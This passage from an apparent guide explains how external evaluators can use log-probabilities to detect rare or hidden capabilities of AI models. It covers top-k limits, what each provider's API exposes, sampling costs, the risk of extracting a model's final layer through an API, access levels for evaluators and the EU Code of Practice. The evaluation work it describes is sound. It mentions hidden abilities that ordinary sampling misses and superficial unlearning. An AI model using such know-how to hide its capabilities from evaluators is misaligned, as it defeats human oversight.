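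The guide includes a short script that checks an endpoint by prompting the model to continue the word "Hello" and checking the response for log-probabilities. An endpoint that returns them only for generated tokens would pass this check but could not be used to score a supplied answer. A safer check is to submit a short text and confirm that the endpoint returns a log-probability for every token after the first.

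### When the right token is not on the list

Suppose an API returns the $k$ most likely tokens at some position, with probabilities $q_1 \geq q_2 \geq \dots \geq q_k$, and the next token of the reference answer is not among them. Its probability $p$ can't be higher than that of the last token on the list, and it can't exceed the probability that the list leaves over:

$$p \leq \min\left(q_k,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\right)$$

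The second token of the six-token answer in the first section has a probability of 0.05. If an API lists only five other tokens, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.06, the evaluator learns only that the missing token has a probability of at most 0.06. If she knows the probabilities of the answer's other five tokens, she can conclude that the whole string has a probability of at most 0.000072, which happens to be close to the true value of 0.00006. But the list could look the same if the missing token had a probability of $10^{-12}$, and the string's probability would then be about $10^{-15}$.

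An upper limit on the string probability is of little use for detecting an ability. If the evaluator knows only that the string probability is below 0.000072, the success probability could still be anything from almost zero to almost one.

Long answers are more likely to run into this problem. If each token has a 1% chance of being off the list, a 500-token answer has a 99% chance of containing at least one such token. Even at 0.1% per token, the chance is 39%.

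OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's chat interfaces, a token outside the top 20 gets a log-probability of −9999.0 to signify that it is very unlikely. But the 21st most likely token can have a probability of up to 1/21, or 4.8%, so evaluators should treat −9999.0 as missing data. A program that adds it to the other log-probabilities will calculate a string probability of zero.

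Top-k log-probabilities can still give an exact string probability if the API lets the evaluator write the beginning of the reply. She supplies the reference answer one token at a time, looking up the log-probability of each next token before adding it. This takes one call per token and works as long as every token is in the top k. Many chat interfaces don't allow this because they treat earlier text from the model as a finished message and start a new one.

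### Tests that suit top-k access

The restriction matters least when every possible answer is one token long. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, describes tests of this kind. The prompt asks the model to rate something, such as how strongly a sentence expresses a causal claim, from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9, and stops just before the number. The probabilities of the numbers show which rating the model prefers and how widely they are spread over the scale. The spread tended to be wider for ambiguous items. A list of the 20 most likely tokens has room for all nine ratings, though an unlikely rating can be missing if enough other tokens are more probable.

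For short factual answers, the list of most likely tokens can show an ability that the reply does not. A model that answers wrongly may have the right answer in second place with a probability of 0.2. The list would also reveal superficial unlearning that only moves an answer from first place to second. Katz points out that a model divides its probability between versions of the same answer, such as "Paris" with and without a space before it, or in capitals. The evaluator should add up the probabilities of the versions on the list, but the total will be too low if some versions are missing.

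Top-k log-probabilities can also help to judge whether a reply is correct. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, trained a detector on the ten most likely tokens at each position of an answer. Earlier detectors used the probabilities but ignored which tokens they belonged to, so they treated a close choice between "big" and "small" the same as one between "big" and "huge", even though only the first suggests that the model might have the fact wrong.

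On three open models, the new detector had an average AUC of 0.79. An earlier detector that used only probabilities had 0.72, and guessing would give 0.5. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a closed model, the new detector had 0.72 and the earlier one 0.67, with no improvement on one of the three sets of questions. The new detector therefore works through a commercial API, but it makes many mistakes and needs training on answers already marked right or wrong. It also assesses only the answers a model has given, so it can't find a correct solution to a hard problem if the model never writes one.

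### What the main providers return

| Provider | Log-probabilities | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Generated tokens, with up to 20 alternatives each | Depends on the model, and some work only with reasoning turned off |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | None | None, and the API returns at most a summary of the reasoning |
| Google | Generated tokens, for some Gemini models | Depends on the model |
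| Models with public weights, including families from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba | Full logits, for anyone who runs the model | The same |

The Anthropic row combines two sources. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets programs written for OpenAI's API use Claude models. The service ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) reports that the Claude API as a whole does not expose log-probabilities.

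According to the same paper, Gemini's standard interface returns log-probabilities if the chosen model supports them, but the Gemini Live API, which is for real-time conversation, does not return them. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, explains that Gemini's log-probabilities were not yet available through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface.

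The provider's API hardly matters for models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's main models. An evaluator with enough computing power can run these models on her own machines and read every logit.

OpenAI's policy is the most complicated, because it depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report that no reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since the company introduced o1-preview, its first. Later models partly changed this. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on the forum, users tested several models released after GPT-5 and did get some log-probabilities back:

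- GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token.
- GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one alternative, but gave a server error when the user asked for two or more.
- In a later test, GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 alternatives, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still gave an error.

These are informal tests from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI may have fixed the errors since. A more lasting restriction is that GPT-5.4 returns log-probabilities only when its reasoning effort is "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that is the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a user may get log-probabilities without noticing that the model is answering without a separate reasoning stage.

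Evaluators can read log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 only when it answers without reasoning, so they can't sample its reasoning and then read the probability of the reference answer. This method doesn't work with Claude either, because its API hides both the log-probabilities and the full reasoning.

OpenAI is removing older models without a reasoning stage from its API and plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. After that, outside researchers won't be able to repeat experiments on them, including the test of the error detector on GPT-4.1.

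Where an API returns log-probabilities, evaluators should check them against the model's behaviour. One forum user suspects that OpenAI calculates the reported values separately from the ones it uses for sampling, to hide information. This is speculation, but the check is easy. If the API gives a first token a probability of 0.2, that token should begin about 200 of 1,000 sampled replies, give or take 25. A larger gap would mean that the reported probabilities don't describe the distribution the replies are sampled from, and the lower bound on the success probability would no longer hold.

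### The cost of sampling instead

The reference answer of six tokens has a string probability of 0.00006. The work needed to measure it depends on the interface:

| Access | Work required | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a supplied text | 1 pass | The string probability, exactly |
| Top-20 log-probabilities, if the evaluator can begin the reply | 6 calls | The string probability, exactly |
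| Text only, if the evaluator can begin the reply | About 22,000 one-token samples | The string probability, with a 10% standard error |
| Text only, with complete replies | About 1.7 million replies | The success probability, with a 10% standard error |

The second row works because each of the six tokens has a probability of at least 0.05, so all of them must be in the top 20.

The third row applies the chain rule without any log-probabilities. At each position, the evaluator supplies the correct tokens so far, samples the next token about 3,700 times and counts how often it is the right one. Multiplying the six frequencies gives an estimate of the string probability. The relative variances of the frequencies roughly add up, so with $m$ samples at each position, the relative error of the product is about

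$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}}$$

For this answer the sum is 36.8, which gives an error of 10% when $m$ is 3,683.

Radvand and colleagues use repeated sampling in a similar way to identify which model wrote a text. In most settings, their test did nearly as well with 1,000 samples as with exact probabilities. Finding a rare ability is harder because a single very unlikely token is enough to make the method impractical. If one of the six tokens had a probability of one in a million, the evaluator would need about 100 million samples at that position alone.

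If the evaluator can't write the beginning of the model's reply, she has to sample complete replies. OpenAI's API returns up to 128 replies per request, so collecting 1.7 million replies to a single question would take about 13,000 requests. Anthropic's compatibility service returns one reply per request, so the evaluator would have to send almost three requests a second for a week.

The price depends mostly on reply length. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, 1.7 million six-token replies would cost about $100, plus the cost of the prompts. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost would be about $33,000. A single scoring pass could not replace these longer samples, because the answer's probability changes with the reasoning.

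The ratio of 1.7 million to one also overstates the advantage of scoring when more than one answer is correct, because a scoring pass measures the probability of one string, while sampling complete replies captures every correct wording. If the answer had the thousand equally likely variants from earlier, about 1,600 replies would measure the 6% success rate with a 10% relative standard error, but the scoring pass would still return 0.00006, the probability of a single variant. An evaluator with access to both methods should take a few hundred samples first and use scoring if none succeeds.

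For some answers, no amount of sampling can replace scoring with log-probabilities. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic fixes the temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.99. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to the chosen value and discards the rest. At 0.99, it always keeps a token with a probability above 0.01 but may discard one with a probability of 0.005. If the API discards any token in the only correct answer, sampling will never produce that answer.

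A success rate of zero is then correct for people who send that prompt through that API. It may be wrong for someone who has the model's weights, or who finds a prompt that makes the discarded token more likely. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do in those cases needs the log-probabilities or control over the sampling settings.

### What log-probabilities can reveal about a model

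Providers have a security reason to restrict access to log-probabilities. A model calculates the logits for its whole vocabulary from its final activations, a much shorter list of numbers. Log-probabilities can reveal the length of this list, called the hidden dimension, which is a clue to the model's size.

In 2024, Carlini and co-authors used a commercial API to extract the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. Finlayson and co-authors independently estimated that dimension at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make such extraction harder.

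Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count such leaks among the main risks of giving outside evaluators log-probabilities. They add that wider access could let an evaluator who works for several companies carry knowledge from one to another, or let an evaluator misuse a version of the model that never refuses.

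They still conclude that log-probabilities are unlikely to pose a significant security risk when the provider gives them to selected evaluators under suitable safeguards. The evaluators can work through a restricted API, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. The provider can log their queries, close their accounts after an agreed period and bind them by contract. The 2024 results are consistent with this conclusion, since the researchers recovered one layer of a model and a measure of its size, far too little to copy it. The risk is harder to control on a public API, because anyone can open an account and the provider knows little about its customers.

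A provider could reduce the risk further by returning less detail. Scoring 1,000 reference answers of 500 tokens each produces 500,000 token log-probabilities, but the evaluator needs only 1,000 totals to get the string probabilities. The provider could also round each total, since an evaluator who wants to distinguish $10^{-5}$ from $10^{-10}$ doesn't need the fourth decimal place. But to see which step of a solution is difficult, or whether a low probability comes from a refusal, the evaluator would need at least a subtotal for each part of the answer.

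Scoring also creates a security problem for the evaluator. Sampling requires her to send the provider only the question, but to score an answer she has to send that too, and it may contain hazardous information or the solutions to a secret test. If the solutions ended up in training data, the test would be useless. Charnock and colleagues mention secure enclaves, protected computing environments that let two parties combine data without showing it to each other. They say these tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

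### Three levels of access

To make negotiations between companies and evaluators clearer, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. Each one includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Time for the evaluation | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Replies and reasoning, saved versions from training, versions that don't refuse, safety filters that can be switched off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
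| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning, control over sampling and the responses of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater capabilities |
| AL3 (white-box) | Adds logits, activations, gradients and custom training objectives | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The levels also cover information about the model, such as its system prompt and the developer's own test results.

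Log-probabilities first appear at AL2, but Charnock and colleagues define them as the log-probabilities of output tokens. A provider could meet this definition with an interface like OpenAI's, which can't score a supplied text. An evaluator who wants the string probability of a reference answer might therefore need AL3 access, although a scoring interface would reveal far less about the model than the activations and gradients included at AL3. Requests for access should explicitly include the ability to score texts the evaluator provides.

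AL1 partly makes up for the lack of log-probabilities because it includes a version of the model that doesn't refuse. In the earlier example, Model A knew a harmful fact but almost never began to comply, while Model B lacked the fact. If the versions without refusals always began the sentence, Model A's would complete it about 10% of the time, so 100 samples would almost certainly reveal the ability. Model B's would complete it about once in ten million tries. Ordinary sampling could then distinguish refusal from ignorance, but it still couldn't detect an ability that rarely appears for other reasons, such as a proof that the model seldom gets right.

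Charnock and colleagues, citing Bucknall and colleagues (2025), also suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, because log-probabilities reduce the number of samples needed for a statistically significant result. This reduction may be small for reasoning models and agents, where most of the variation can come from the text before the final answer.

### The EU Code of Practice

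The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commits the companies that sign it to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with enough information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice and instead refers to best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

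They match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On this reading, a company could provide the minimum level of access, AL1, without giving evaluators any log-probabilities. They caution that meeting the first or second standard does not necessarily satisfy the Code, and that others may interpret the Code differently.

For monitoring after release, the Code requires signatories to give external evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, together with its reasoning. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. It also expects companies to minimise the risk that a test fails to bring out an ability. Charnock and colleagues use this expectation to argue for access to activations and custom training, but it supports access to log-probabilities too, since a model that rarely shows an ability can easily score zero on a few hundred samples.

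A separate standard for external evaluations, AEF-1, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". For an evaluator measuring a success probability of one in a million, that access would plausibly include log-probabilities. Like the Code, AEF-1 leaves the parties to work out which access methods are sufficient.

### What evaluators have received

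Charnock and colleagues compared their access levels with public reports of evaluations up to January 2026. External evaluators could usually query the model and read its replies, sometimes with its reasoning, but could not see its internals. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States more access, including several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores and details of known weaknesses. This helped the institutes test the safeguards, but a filter's score does not show how likely the model is to write a particular answer.

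Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities as the current state of the art based on an example from 2023, when OpenAI let users view them for output tokens. OpenAI has since restricted this feature for many of its reasoning models. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which external evaluators had tested white-box access on a closed model.

Evaluators also often had little time. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. No company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. OpenAI gave METR, another evaluation organisation, access to a model's reasoning and a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement could be valuable if the internal tests included log-probabilities, but outsiders would have to trust the company.

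Charnock and colleagues based their comparison on published reports, so some evaluators may have had more access than the reports show. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies, because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the remaining risk.
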